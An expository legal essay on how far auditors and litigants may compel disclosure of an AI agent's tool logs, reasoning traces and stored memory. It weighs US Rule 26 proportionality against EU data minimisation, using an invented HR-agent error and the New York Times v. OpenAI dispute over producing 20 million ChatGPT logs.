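# How Far Auditors May Compel Disclosure of an AI Agent's Memory and Reasoning

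## What an AI agent records and what proportionate disclosure means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as email, search or code. Where a chatbot would answer a question and stop, an agent may search a mailbox, open a dozen messages, draft a reply and send it, with nobody watching each step. When such a task goes wrong, anyone trying to find out why has to work from the records the agent left. *Stored memory* is information an agent keeps from one session to use in later ones. The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. The *tool log* records each tool call the agent made, with its inputs and results.

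Here, an overseer is anyone entitled to examine an agent's conduct, whether an auditor, a regulator, an evaluator or the opposing party in a lawsuit. The operator is the company that runs the agent or holds its records. A third party is any other person whose data is in the records, often because they once wrote to somebody who used an agent. An overseer who gets too little information cannot tell carelessness from bad luck, but full disclosure also exposes third parties' illnesses, salaries and legal troubles. The usual legal answer is proportionality, which means that what a demand is likely to show must justify its burden and intrusion. Courts have spent decades working out how this applies to paper and email but have barely begun to do so for agents.

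### Three records of one mistake

In an invented case, a firm lets an AI agent run its HR manager's inbox. The firm has decided to dismiss Tom Reyes, and the manager tells the agent to send "the Reyes letter". The agent searches the mailbox for the name. The results include an email from the firm's outside lawyer about how to handle Tom's dismissal, and a medical note from a colleague, Joan Pike, who mentions that Ana Reyes will cover her shifts during treatment. The agent sends the letter to Ana instead of Tom.

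Each time the agent calls a tool, the software around the model automatically records the call and its result in the tool log, including the search, the text of the messages, the instruction to send, the address and the time. An overseer can use the log to establish what the agent did and in what order. The log also accumulates other people's words, because opening a message copies its text into the log. Pike's diagnosis and the lawyer's advice are recorded verbatim, though neither Pike nor the lawyer wrote to the agent.

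The model writes the reasoning trace between one action and the next. Here the trace might include the two people named Reyes, the mention of Ana in Pike's note, and the conclusion that Ana is the likelier recipient. Unlike most of the tool log, it bears on why the letter went astray, though how far such text reflects what drove the model is disputed. It also contains things that nobody at the firm wrote. An engineer's blog post, *Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off* (tianpan.co, 2026), describes typical traces as containing abandoned plans, drafts of actions the agent never took, and speculation about customers by name. The trace of the Reyes run could well include a guess that Pike will not return to work. If so, an overseer would receive a false statement about her health that she does not know exists.

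Stored memory builds up more slowly and is harder to trace to a source. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) describes memories as typically discrete inferences about the user, stored in ordinary language and used in later requests. It adds that an agent may also draw inferences from the user's conversations with other people, and that these may be wrong. Suppose that in January the agent read a thread about the end of one of Ana's projects and stored the line "A. Reyes: leaving in spring". That line would explain the mistake better than anything in the March records, and an overseer who asked only for those records would miss it.

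Memory also lets an agent use data outside the setting where somebody first shared it. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* describes a user who asks an agent to find a physical therapist. The agent later uses that request to recommend insurance cover during an application for disability accommodations. The brief links this to the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents connect to calendars, email, file stores and other services. An agent that uses it can gather facts from several services and store them together. In the HR case, Pike's sick leave could turn up months later in a memory entry about holiday rotas.

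Settings largely determine how long these records last. Memory persists by design until somebody deletes it or a time limit runs out. The operator's logging system may keep traces and tool logs indefinitely, since storage is cheap and engineers use old traces to diagnose failures. These records can also be lost without anyone choosing to destroy them. The law firm K&L Gates warns in *Preserving AI Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) that telling employees not to delete anything may achieve little if vendor or company settings keep overwriting interaction histories and audit logs.

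The company that supplies the model may hold another copy, or may have agreed to keep none. Under "zero data retention" the supplier does not store prompts and outputs after processing, with exceptions that vary by provider. This protects Pike but also removes evidence. On December 3, 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who assess corporate compliance programs. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its AI systems did, and whether zero data retention was a reasonable choice given the risks. The guidance creates no new duty to keep records, but a firm that deletes its agent's traces to protect its staff may one day have to defend the deletion to a prosecutor. In the European Union,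 the AI Act will require logging, including keeping logs for at least six months, but legislators have postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the legal news site ComplexDiscovery.

### The American discovery rules

If Ana Reyes sues in the US, each side can compel the other to hand over evidence during a stage of the lawsuit called discovery. In federal courts, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the scope of discovery. Under the current text, which the University of Iowa reprints in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, a party may obtain any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defense and "proportional to the needs of the case". Rule 26(b)(1) lists six considerations for judging proportionality.

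| Factor in Rule 26(b)(1) | In Ana Reyes's lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Importance of the issues at stake | A person's job, and how far a firm may leave dismissals to software |
| Amount in controversy | Some lost pay, perhaps not much |
| The parties' relative access to the information | The firm has every record; Reyes has the letter |
| The parties' resources | The firm can pay for a search; Reyes probably cannot |
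| Importance of the discovery in resolving the issues | High for the run that sent the letter, low for most of the year's mail |
| Whether burden or expense outweighs likely benefit | Exporting one run costs little; checking a year of mail for privileged material costs a lot |

The rule does not assign weights to the factors, but the advisory committee that moved them to their present place in 2015 explained how it expected people to argue about them. In a note reproduced in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, it wrote that a party claiming a burden usually has the best, and perhaps the only, information about it, and that a boilerplate objection is not enough. A party claiming that a request is important should be able to explain how the material bears on the issues. Where one side holds nearly all the information, as employers usually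 do, the committee thought that the heavier burden of responding falls on that side "and properly so". It also cautioned that money is only one factor among several, which matters for a claim as small as Ana's.

On these terms she should get the tool log and the trace of the run that sent the letter, along with any memory entries the agent used in that run. The firm's one respectable objection would be that the tool log already proves what happened, since Rule 26(b)(2)(C) says a judge must limit discovery that is unreasonably cumulative or available from a more convenient or less burdensome source. Reyes would reply that her case depends on whether the firm left the agent to guess between two employees, and that the trace is the best evidence of guessing. She has the better argument for that one run, but it weakens with each further run she requests.

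None of the six factors in the table mentions the privacy of outsiders such as Joan Pike, so a court has to consider hers by reading "burden" broadly or by issuing a protective order, which limits who may see disclosed material and what they may do with it. Under Rule 26(c) a judge may, for good cause, protect a party or person from "annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense". The judge can forbid a disclosure, put certain matters off limits, choose a different method of discovery, or restrict how confidential commercial information may be disclosed. One common restriction is the "attorneys' eyes only" designation, under which the opposing side's lawyers and approved experts see the material but their client does not. Only a party, or a person from whom someone seeks discovery, may move for a protective order, and Pike is neither, since the firm holds the records. She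 has to rely on her employer to speak up for her, or find out about the lawsuit and seek leave to intervene.

The lawyer's email has much firmer protection. Under Rule 26(b)(5)(A), a party that withholds material as privileged must expressly claim the privilege and describe the material well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing the protected content. Parties usually do this with a privilege log, which gives each withheld item's date, sender, recipient and a short description such as "legal advice on a personnel matter". *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (Arnold & Porter, 2025) notes that the rules do not mandate such logs, and that since December 1, 2025 the parties have had to discuss at the start of discovery how they will meet the requirement.

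Finding every copy of a lawyer's message is harder when an agent has processed it than when it exists only in email. The message appears in the mailbox, in the tool log as the result of a call, and possibly in the trace as a paraphrase that shares no distinctive words with the original. A reviewer who searches for the lawyer's name will find the first two copies but may miss the paraphrase.

If the firm hands over a copy by mistake, Rule 26(b)(5)(B) lets it notify Reyes's lawyers, who must then return, sequester or destroy the material and may not use it until a court has resolved the privilege claim. Whether the mistake waived the privilege is a separate question, governed by Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (the text and official explanatory note are in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence, Article V. Privileges*, 2023). By default, under Rule 502(b),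 an inadvertent disclosure does not waive the privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. Rule 502(d) offers stronger protection by allowing a federal court to order that a disclosure connected with the litigation before it is not a waiver. The order then holds in every other federal and state proceeding, even against people who were never part of the case, and it can apply however careless the firm was. Favro, in *Addressing the Shifting Landscape for Rule 502(d) Non-Waiver Orders*, reports that some courts have begun to insist on both sides' agreement before they enter such an order, although the rule's text doesn't require it.

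All of Rule 502 concerns lawyers' communications and material prepared for litigation. It does nothing for the medical note.

### No ruling yet on a reasoning trace

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an operator must hand over an AI agent's reasoning trace. The ordinary rules probably apply. The law firm Kilpatrick surveyed the case law in *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* and found that courts have consistently used the traditional framework for electronic records, with no special standard for AI. K&L Gates reached the same view of prompts, outputs and activity logs in *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026). It cited a New York copyright case in which one magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce millions of ChatGPT logs and refused a demand for The New York Times's records of its own AI tools. A trace is also an electronic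 record, and Rule 26 contains no exception for it. But these rulings deal with what people typed and what a chatbot answered, so applying them to the text a model writes before it acts is an argument by analogy.

Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a district judge's holding that Rule 26 requires an expert witness to disclose the prompts her team used to pick documents for her to review, because they are part of the basis for her opinions. The team had kept no complete record of the prompts. The holding concerns instructions that people wrote, but its logic, that whoever relies on a selection has to show how it was made, would extend fairly easily to an agent that did the selecting.

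The nearest ruling on an agent itself is *Airbnb v. Tillman*, which a magistrate judge in Kansas decided on December 2, 2026. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Alan Tillman, who was defending a trademark suit without a lawyer, kept Airbnb's confidential files on his hard drive and let a workspace in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, read the folder. The protective order required anyone who intended to submit such files to an AI tool to certify first, in writing, that they could delete the material from the tool, that unauthorized people could not reach it, and that the environment was secure. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing, but the judge held that giving the program access was submission. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, though she refused to ban AI from the case altogether.

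The decision covers what an agent may read and leaves open what an overseer may read of the agent's records, but it still bears on disclosure. Tillman conceded that he could erase his own folder but could not vouch for the AI provider's retention and backup systems, so a promise to delete an agent's records may be only as reliable as the supplier's practices. An overseer who receives a large number of logs will very probably use AI to read them. By the Kansas court's reasoning, that would be another submission of Pike's medical note, to another company's systems, and the terms of disclosure ought to cover it.

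### The European test

When a public authority in the EU interferes with a right such as privacy, courts ask whether the measure is suitable for its aim, whether it is necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well, and whether it is excessive for what it achieves. A demand for disclosure must pass all three tests. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires anyone who handles personal data, including private companies, to follow the principle of data minimisation. Under Article 5, the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. This applies both to the operator that hands over records and to the auditor who receives and keeps them.

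Pike's note bears on the mistake, because the search returned it and the trace drew on it. But an overseer needs to know only that a message about shift cover brought up Ana's name, so under the test the firm should mask the diagnosis. If someone filed a motion, an American judge might well order the same.

The American and European tests treat the burden of disclosure differently. An operator can copy a year of agent logs in an afternoon, and under the American test that low burden counts in favor of disclosure. Under the European test, disclosure isn't necessary just because the logs are easy to copy. The difference is smaller in practice because American judges also weigh privacy. The order for the ChatGPT logs, for example, required OpenAI to anonymize them.

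Agents also strain the European principles. New America argues that under the GDPR a company is supposed to set its purposes in advance, while an agent recombines data as each task requires, and that minimisation is hard to enforce when memory is spread across many services. An overseer may therefore find more in the records than the operator should have collected, which makes wide disclosure more harmful but also gives a privacy regulator a reason to inspect them.

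### When the overseer is an auditor

Rule 26 applies to litigants and to people they draw into a case, so it neither empowers nor restrains an outside auditor. A regulator's powers come from statute and a private auditor's usually come from a contract, so applying the discovery rules to an audit is, again, reasoning by analogy. There is a good case for the analogy, because civil courts have long experience of making one organization open its files to another that distrusts it, and few other bodies of rules deal so precisely with privilege, burden and mistakes. But an audit lacks several things that the rules depend on in a lawsuit.

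An auditor may have no specific allegation. Discovery is tied to the claims and defenses, more closely since 2015, when the rule-makers removed a provision that let judges, for good cause, order discovery of anything relevant to the "subject matter" of a case. An auditor who wants to know whether an HR agent handles dismissals safely is asking a subject-matter question. There are no "issues" for the records to help resolve unless the auditor writes some down beforehand. Yet an audit that had to wait for an accusation would be close to useless. If the manager had caught the Reyes letter within the hour and apologized, nobody would have sued, and the fault would still be there. An auditor can reasonably begin with a sample of runs, though this means reading about people who have no connection with any wrong.

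Audits also recur, unlike lawsuits. When a lawsuit ends, protective orders commonly require the parties to return or destroy confidential material. An annual auditor has a legitimate reason to keep last year's records, to compare them with this year's, and after five years may know more about Joan Pike's health than her manager does. Repeated audits also let the operator see which records the auditor opens, and it can then log fewer records of that kind or keep them for a shorter time.

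Some differences between an auditor and an opponent in court support wider access for the auditor. Ana Reyes's lawyers want to win and will use whatever helps. An auditor has no claim against the firm, can owe a duty of confidence, and need never show the records to anybody with a grudge. A medical note does less harm when an auditor sees it, which is a reason to let auditors see some things that a court would keep from an opponent.

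A privilege log works in court because a judge can rule on a doubtful entry, if necessary after reading the document under seal. A private audit has no judge, and that role is the hardest to replace. When a firm tells a private auditor that part of a trace is privileged, the auditor can accept that, note the gap in the report, or resign. Rule 502(d) does not apply either, because it requires litigation pending before a federal court. A US regulator is somewhat better placed, because the default rule on inadvertent disclosure covers material a company gives a federal agency, including one investigating it. A private auditor outside any lawsuit can offer neither protection. If the firm let its auditor read the lawyer's email, Ana Reyes could later argue that the firm had given up the privilege, and a confidentiality clause in the audit contract would not settle the point against her, because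 she never signed it. A well-advised firm may therefore withhold more from an auditor it trusts than from an opponent in a lawsuit.

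## The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs

A copyright case about ChatGPT is the closest American judges have come to saying how many records an operator must hand over. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of Times articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated them to users. Judge Sidney Stein in New York is now hearing that suit together with similar ones from the Daily News, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and Ziff Davis, and with class actions by authors. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules on the disputes over evidence, and Stein can set those rulings aside only if they are clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

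Much of the proof was in ChatGPT's output logs, which store what users typed and what the chatbot answered. The production orders cover only conversations with the consumer version of ChatGPT, so the analogy with agents is imperfect, but it is fairly close on sampling and the operator's control of the evidence.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The dispute began in January 2025, when the publishers asked Wang to stop OpenAI from discarding logs that might contain their articles. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to keep only the conversations that mentioned them, according to the publishers' later motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, including chats that users had chosen to delete.

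Stein left the order in place that June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That inference could hold even though most people who delete chats presumably have other reasons. An order filed on October 9, 2025, ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats as of September 26. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI's running account of the case, presents this as a fight that restored users' control over their private chats.

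OpenAI compresses old conversations before moving them to offline storage, and after that only a few details, such as the date, are searchable. OpenAI (2025) explained in an objection filed that November that it would have to decompress billions of other chats to find every one that mentioned the Times. Both sides therefore accepted that they would work from a sample. In May the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million in June, and in July the publishers asked Wang to order 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024.

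The publishers and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations contained relevant output. When such conversations, or hits, are this rare, the precision of an estimate from a random sample depends almost entirely on the number of hits in it. If the hit rate is *p*, a sample of *n* conversations has an expected *np* hits, and the 95% margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is about 1.96/√(*np*).

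| Sample size | Expected hits at 0.001% | Margin | Expected hits at 0.006% | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200 | ±14% | 1,200 | ±6% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | ±6% | 7,200 | ±2% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | ±2% | 84,000 | ±1% |

A sample of 20 million logs is plainly enough to estimate a single overall rate. The argument for a larger sample is that the hits are divided among several publishers, and a small outlet might find only a handful of its own articles among 200 hits. In August the publishers accepted 20 million logs and reserved the right to ask for more. They picked the conversations themselves from a list of metadata that OpenAI had supplied, so at that stage OpenAI could not choose which logs they would see.

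### The offer of search results

On October 14 the publishers asked OpenAI to commit to producing the whole sample. OpenAI refused and offered instead to find and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. The publishers said OpenAI had gone back on an agreement, while OpenAI said the parties had never settled what would happen to the sample once it existed. The next day the publishers asked Wang to compel OpenAI to produce it.

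OpenAI filed a detailed version of its offer on October 30. It would use search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words shared with a given article, and produce the conversations it found. For the rest, it would supply the output of classifiers, programs that label each conversation by type, so that both sides could count kinds of use without reading the chats. In an updated objection of December 10, OpenAI (2025) used the publishers' estimate to argue that at least 99.994% of the sample could stay private. On those figures, OpenAI would have produced between 200 and 1,200 conversations.

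The publishers replied that negotiating search terms would expose their lawyers' thinking, which was a weak objection because both sides had been exchanging search terms throughout the case. The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) makes a better one, that an offer to run the search and report the results also shifts control to the operator. If the operator holds the tools and decides what counts as a match, the other side cannot check that the results are complete or try a different idea. For example, a search for shared wording could miss a ChatGPT paraphrase that is close enough to an article to replace it for a reader.

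The two sides had in a sense swapped positions on searching the logs. The publishers say that earlier in the case they asked for each month's logs to be searched for their content before OpenAI deleted or compressed them, and that OpenAI said it lacked the means. OpenAI's two positions are compatible, since searching 20 million unpacked conversations is a much smaller job than searching billions. Still, if the parties had agreed on a search method at the start, OpenAI might not have had to preserve every deleted chat for months.

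Searching for hits would work less well on an agent's records. A copied article leaves a distinctive string of words, but an agent that sends Tom Reyes's letter to Ana leaves no phrase that would distinguish that run from thousands of correct ones. Classifiers and metadata look more useful there. At a hearing in May 2025, as OpenAI quotes her, Wang had already told the parties to use "classifiers and non-content information" to investigate logs from OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies build products on its models. Many agents run through such interfaces. She gave this direction at a hearing, to avoid privacy problems, but for agents it may be as good a guide as the order for the consumer chats.

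### Why chats that copied nothing were relevant

Magistrate Judge Wang granted the publishers' request in a two-page *Order* on November 7, 2025. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why the existing protective order and the company's "exhaustive de-identification" of the logs did not adequately protect users. She did not discuss whether 20 million conversations were relevant or proportionate. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused in an opinion dated December 2, this time with an analysis under Rule 26.

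She found every log in the sample relevant. Conversations that reproduce all or part of an article bear on the publishers' claims. The others bear on OpenAI's fair use defense because they contain "other user activity". Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI's argument depends partly on the claim that people overwhelmingly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the plaintiffs' works. A chat about how to poach an egg supports that claim, so the publishers may examine it to test the claim.

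In reply, OpenAI pointed out that the publishers' own discovery requests had asked only for logs "related to" their content. It accepted that the remaining logs had some general relevance to its defense, but said that classifiers could measure the breadth of ChatGPT's uses without exposing what anybody wrote. The publishers could fairly distrust labels from their opponent's software, but they would not need 20 million conversations to check them. By the standard formula for sample size, 10,000 conversations drawn at random are enough to estimate the share devoted to any given use to within about one percentage point. Twenty million are useful for finding rare copies of the publishers' content, but that calls for a search. Wang was right that the logs were relevant, but the defense alone hardly explains why the publishers needed to be able to read all of them.

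The publishers also tried to show that far more of the logs concerned their claims directly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), which they cited, put between 14% and 24% of conversations in the category "Seeking Information". OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to Wang on November 14 that somebody who asks about a health condition, or the number of stars in the Milky Way, is also seeking information. The category is too broad to measure news use, and it is thousands of times larger than the publishers' earlier estimate, which counted only output that might contain their content.

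Wang's reasoning, if applied to agents, would make many of their records relevant, including those of runs that went well. If an operator defends itself by saying that its HR agent misdirects one letter in 10,000, the other 9,999 runs become relevant, because nobody can check the rate without them. An auditor needs them for the same reason, with or without a lawsuit. For most purposes, it would be enough to count the successful runs and read a random sample of them. An operator worried about its staff's privacy should propose this before it cites an error rate in its defense.

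### Privacy as "only one factor"

Wang accepted that the privacy interests of ChatGPT's users were "sincere", but treated them as "only one factor" in the proportionality analysis. She weighed them against the relevance of the logs and what she considered a minimal burden on OpenAI and its users. She relied on several protections: sampling had cut the number of conversations from tens of billions to 20 million, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and the logs came under the protective order, with its attorneys' eyes only restriction.

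OpenAI disputed each of these. It called the reduction in numbers "cold comfort" to the people whose conversations remained in the sample. Sampling lowers the chance that any one conversation is included to about one in a thousand or less, but a regular user with a thousand stored chats could still have one among the 20 million, and sampling does not protect that chat. OpenAI also argued that its de-identification process would remove names and account numbers but was not designed to remove medical details, source code or trading strategies. It complained that Wang had let the Times withhold its own AI logs, which held similar private material.

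OpenAI's main authority was *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision of the federal appeals court for New York. The trial judge had ordered defendants to give the Securities and Exchange Commission thousands of wiretapped conversations involving hundreds of innocent people. The appeals court held that he should first have limited the disclosure to relevant conversations. A protective order was not sufficient, it added, because it would not stop the initial disclosure to the agency. This is the best point in OpenAI's brief, because some people are harmed when lawyers read their private conversations, and a protective order limits only what happens afterward.

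In a letter of November 12, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the whole privacy argument a pretext, one more attempt to evade producing evidence. Wang was also suspicious, and asked in a footnote to the December opinion why OpenAI would have spent time and money de-identifying all 20 million conversations if it had never meant to produce them. OpenAI answered that it always de-identifies logs before analyzing their content, and that it had done so with a million messages for *How People Use ChatGPT*, even though none of the researchers could read them. That explanation is plausible, and it also suggests that OpenAI can learn a good deal from chats without showing them to anyone.

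Stein affirmed both orders on January 5, 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That standard did not require him to decide whether he would have chosen the same remedy. He held that Wang had balanced privacy adequately and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible. OpenAI had relied on the part of Rule 26 that requires judges to limit discovery that can be obtained from a "less burdensome" source. But OpenAI's alternative came from the same source and would have yielded less information, so the rule did not fit it well.

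Stein distinguished *Rajaratnam* because the government had recorded those calls secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, and nobody disputed that the company could lawfully keep them. This distinction matters for agents because many of the people in an agent's records gave the operator nothing. Joan Pike's medical note, for example, reached the log only because the agent searched the HR manager's mailbox. *Rajaratnam* does not clearly cover her case either, since nobody wiretapped her and the firm may well have been entitled to process its own mail. But an overseer who cites the ChatGPT order to obtain her note would be relying on a choice she never made. The same problem arises for the relatives and colleagues whom chatbot users write about.

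On December 4, two days after the opinion, Wang also told OpenAI to give the same 20 million conversations to the authors in the class actions, who had not filed their own motion. Once an operator has prepared records for one opponent, giving them to another adds almost no burden for the operator, and the burden on the people in the records is easy to overlook.

### Noom, Concord and Udio

In *Nichols v. Noom*, a 2021 case from the same New York court, the plaintiffs, who were customers of a weight-loss app, asked for the unfiltered chat logs of 2,500 users. Magistrate Judge Parker worried about how much "highly personal, irrelevant information" they would receive about strangers' food anxieties and other troubles. She ordered the parties to apply search terms and held that the plaintiffs were not entitled to the remaining chats. OpenAI noted that its case involved 8,000 times as many conversations.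 Wang rejected the comparison, reasoning that the remaining chats in *Noom* were irrelevant, whereas all of the ChatGPT logs bore on fair use. The odd result is that a defendant whose defense rests on how people generally use its product exposes more of its users than one with a narrower defense, and the users have no say in which defense it picks.

Wang drew instead on *Concord v. Anthropic*, a California case in which music publishers are suing Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. The judge there used Cochran's formula, a standard way to calculate the sample size needed for a given margin of error, and in August 2025 directed Anthropic to produce a complete sample of five million records. Wang asked why OpenAI should not have to do the same. According to OpenAI, Anthropic had volunteered the whole sample, so the California judge never had to decide whether to filter it first.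 The sentence Wang quoted from the California order supports OpenAI here, because the need for privacy it mentions is that of the music publishers while they review the records, not that of the people who had talked to Claude. Each of Anthropic's five million records was also a single prompt with its answer, while each of OpenAI's 20 million was an entire conversation.

*Concord* is therefore a poor precedent for overriding a privacy objection, but a good one for calculating a sample size instead of negotiating it. It also shows how a concession by one operator, Anthropic, can weaken the position of another, OpenAI. Neither company's users had a say in the concession or the order.

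In the record companies' case against Udio, which makes an AI music generator, the parties hired a neutral statistician. This is probably the most useful of the three approaches for auditors of agents. A neutral statistician can define the population of records and draw a random sample, so that neither the operator nor the overseer can choose runs that favor its side. But the statistician can sample only from what the operator has kept and cannot control what the operator later masks, and both problems arose in the OpenAI case.

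### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI made the sample available on December 15, 2025, while its objection was still before Stein. The publishers say OpenAI had used an AI tool to apply more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing on January 15, Wang compared that figure with about 15.4 million logs, which works out to roughly 1,230 redactions per log. If each redaction removed only one word, the average log lost two or three printed pages. The publishers quote her from the transcript as calling this "mind boggling" and the data "unusable".

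OpenAI had given some warning in a footnote to its November 14 letter, writing that handing over the entire sample raised privacy concerns that its original plan had not contemplated, and that it would "augment" its de-identification process if it had to do so. The company later described the redactions as "intentionally robust". They may have an innocent explanation. A tool meant to catch medical details and trading strategies as well as names can't always identify what is private, and one designed to be cautious will remove a great deal. OpenAI had also spent weeks telling the court that removing names was not enough. But the heavy redaction also served OpenAI's interests, since it left the publishers with little they could search. Wang was unimpressed and remarked that OpenAI had already fought for months over whether to provide the logs at all.

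On January 22 OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. According to the publishers, it still masked their names and web domains in places, which hampered their searches. Hiding a newspaper's web address does not obviously protect any user's privacy, so such mistakes are fairly easy to catch if somebody looks early. The parties could have run the redaction tool on a few thousand conversations and argued over the results before OpenAI processed the rest.

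The same thing could ruin an agent's records. If a redaction tool replaced every name in the Reyes run with "NAME", the log would show that the manager asked for a letter to NAME and that the agent sent a letter to NAME, which would hide the mistake. Labeling Tom "Person A" and Ana "Person B" throughout would keep the mistake visible while revealing little about either of them. An overseer should therefore settle both whether and how the operator will mask the data.

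OpenAI also controlled how its opponents could examine the evidence. It says it provided the logs under access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing data that was not directly relevant. Earlier in the case, the publishers had to inspect its training data on OpenAI's own machines, in a single room in San Francisco. In November 2024 they complained that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of these machines. OpenAI says the publishers had requested a settings change, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive they were using incorrectly, and that no actual data was lost. Controlled rooms are a sensible way to protect third parties, but they make the overseer dependent on the operator's technicians. OpenAI also told the publishers that it had no document explaining all the fields in its conversation logs.

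### The 88 million and the missing logs

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, all from before it introduced a filter to block the repetition of protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from that period are valuable because conversations after the filter was introduced could make earlier copying look rarer than it was. Wang's order was short, and she said a fuller opinion would follow.

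The figure matches two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI had assembled for internal tests. The publishers say the larger one existed, already de-identified, by June 2023, two years before OpenAI began preparing the 20 million. OpenAI had resisted producing these collections, partly on privacy grounds and partly because it considered them unrepresentative. In May 2026, it told the publishers that the 78 million had been available to them since April 2025 on the machine set up for inspecting training data. The publishers reply that OpenAI had either forgotten that it had disclosed the data or buried it. By either account, the data was open to inspection while OpenAI was arguing that disclosure would harm its users.

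On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked Wang to sanction OpenAI. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* reports that Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". The motion rests largely on the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had signed five declarations about what the company could and could not search. Wang had ordered a second deposition after finding that Monaco was poorly prepared for the first and that OpenAI's objections had obstructed it. According to the publishers, he then admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI had been able to search large sets of conversations all along. The public version of the motion blacks out most of the testimony, so outsiders cannot judge how far it contradicts the declarations. OpenAI may have searched 78 million logs and still been unable to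 search all of them.

The publishers also allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after Wang's May 2025 order. They say it lost more than a million of the conversations they had selected for the sample, about 5%, and replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The motion gives the total as 10%, or more than two million logs, but its two figures add up to about 1.7 million, a little under 9%. Wang has not found that OpenAI broke the preservation order, though she said in February 2026 that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether it had complied.

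Even the smaller total could matter, because the margins of error in the table above account for chance but not for bias. At the publishers' lower estimate, a million typical conversations would contain about 10 hits, and replacing them with other typical conversations would leave the total about the same. But suppose the missing chats were ten times as likely as the rest to contain an article, perhaps because users who wanted to get around a paywall tended to delete the evidence. The original 20 million would then have contained about 290 hits and the sample with replacements about 200, a shortfall of nearly a third, which is well outside the stated margin of 14%. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether anything like this happened. The publishers' expert claims that the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched live web pages, but the numbers are redacted in the motion.

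The publishers' figures for lost conversations include chats that users deleted themselves or held in a mode that keeps no history. Honoring those requests protects users but also destroys evidence. As a partial solution, the publishers suggest searching conversations before they are deleted. They say OpenAI keeps conversations in searchable form for 30 days before deleting or compressing them. An agent's operator could likewise keep recent runs briefly, save a random sample and any runs flagged by an agreed test, and let the rest expire. The test and the sampling method would have to be in place before a dispute, because an operator that already knows the accusation could choose them to exclude damaging runs.

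The publishers want Wang to sanction OpenAI by barring it from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose and ordering it to pay their legal costs. They also want her to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly, and to tell the jury so. That finding would be the most drastic sanction, because it would treat a failure to produce evidence as proof of the disputed copying. When a party fails to preserve electronic records, Rule 37(e) lets a judge presume that the lost material was unfavorable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. The publishers argue that Wang can reach the same result without proof of that intent by sanctioning OpenAI under other parts of Rule 37 for disobeying her orders.

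OpenAI replied in mid-August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and looking for an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It defended the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent on what it called one of the largest and most complex productions in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that the company also argued that the publishers had based their motion on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterization of events.

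As of early December 2026, no ruling on the motion appears to be public. OpenAI's timeline of the case, which runs to October 30, lists none. OpenAI would probably have announced a win, though it might have left out a defeat.

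## Privilege claims over AI records

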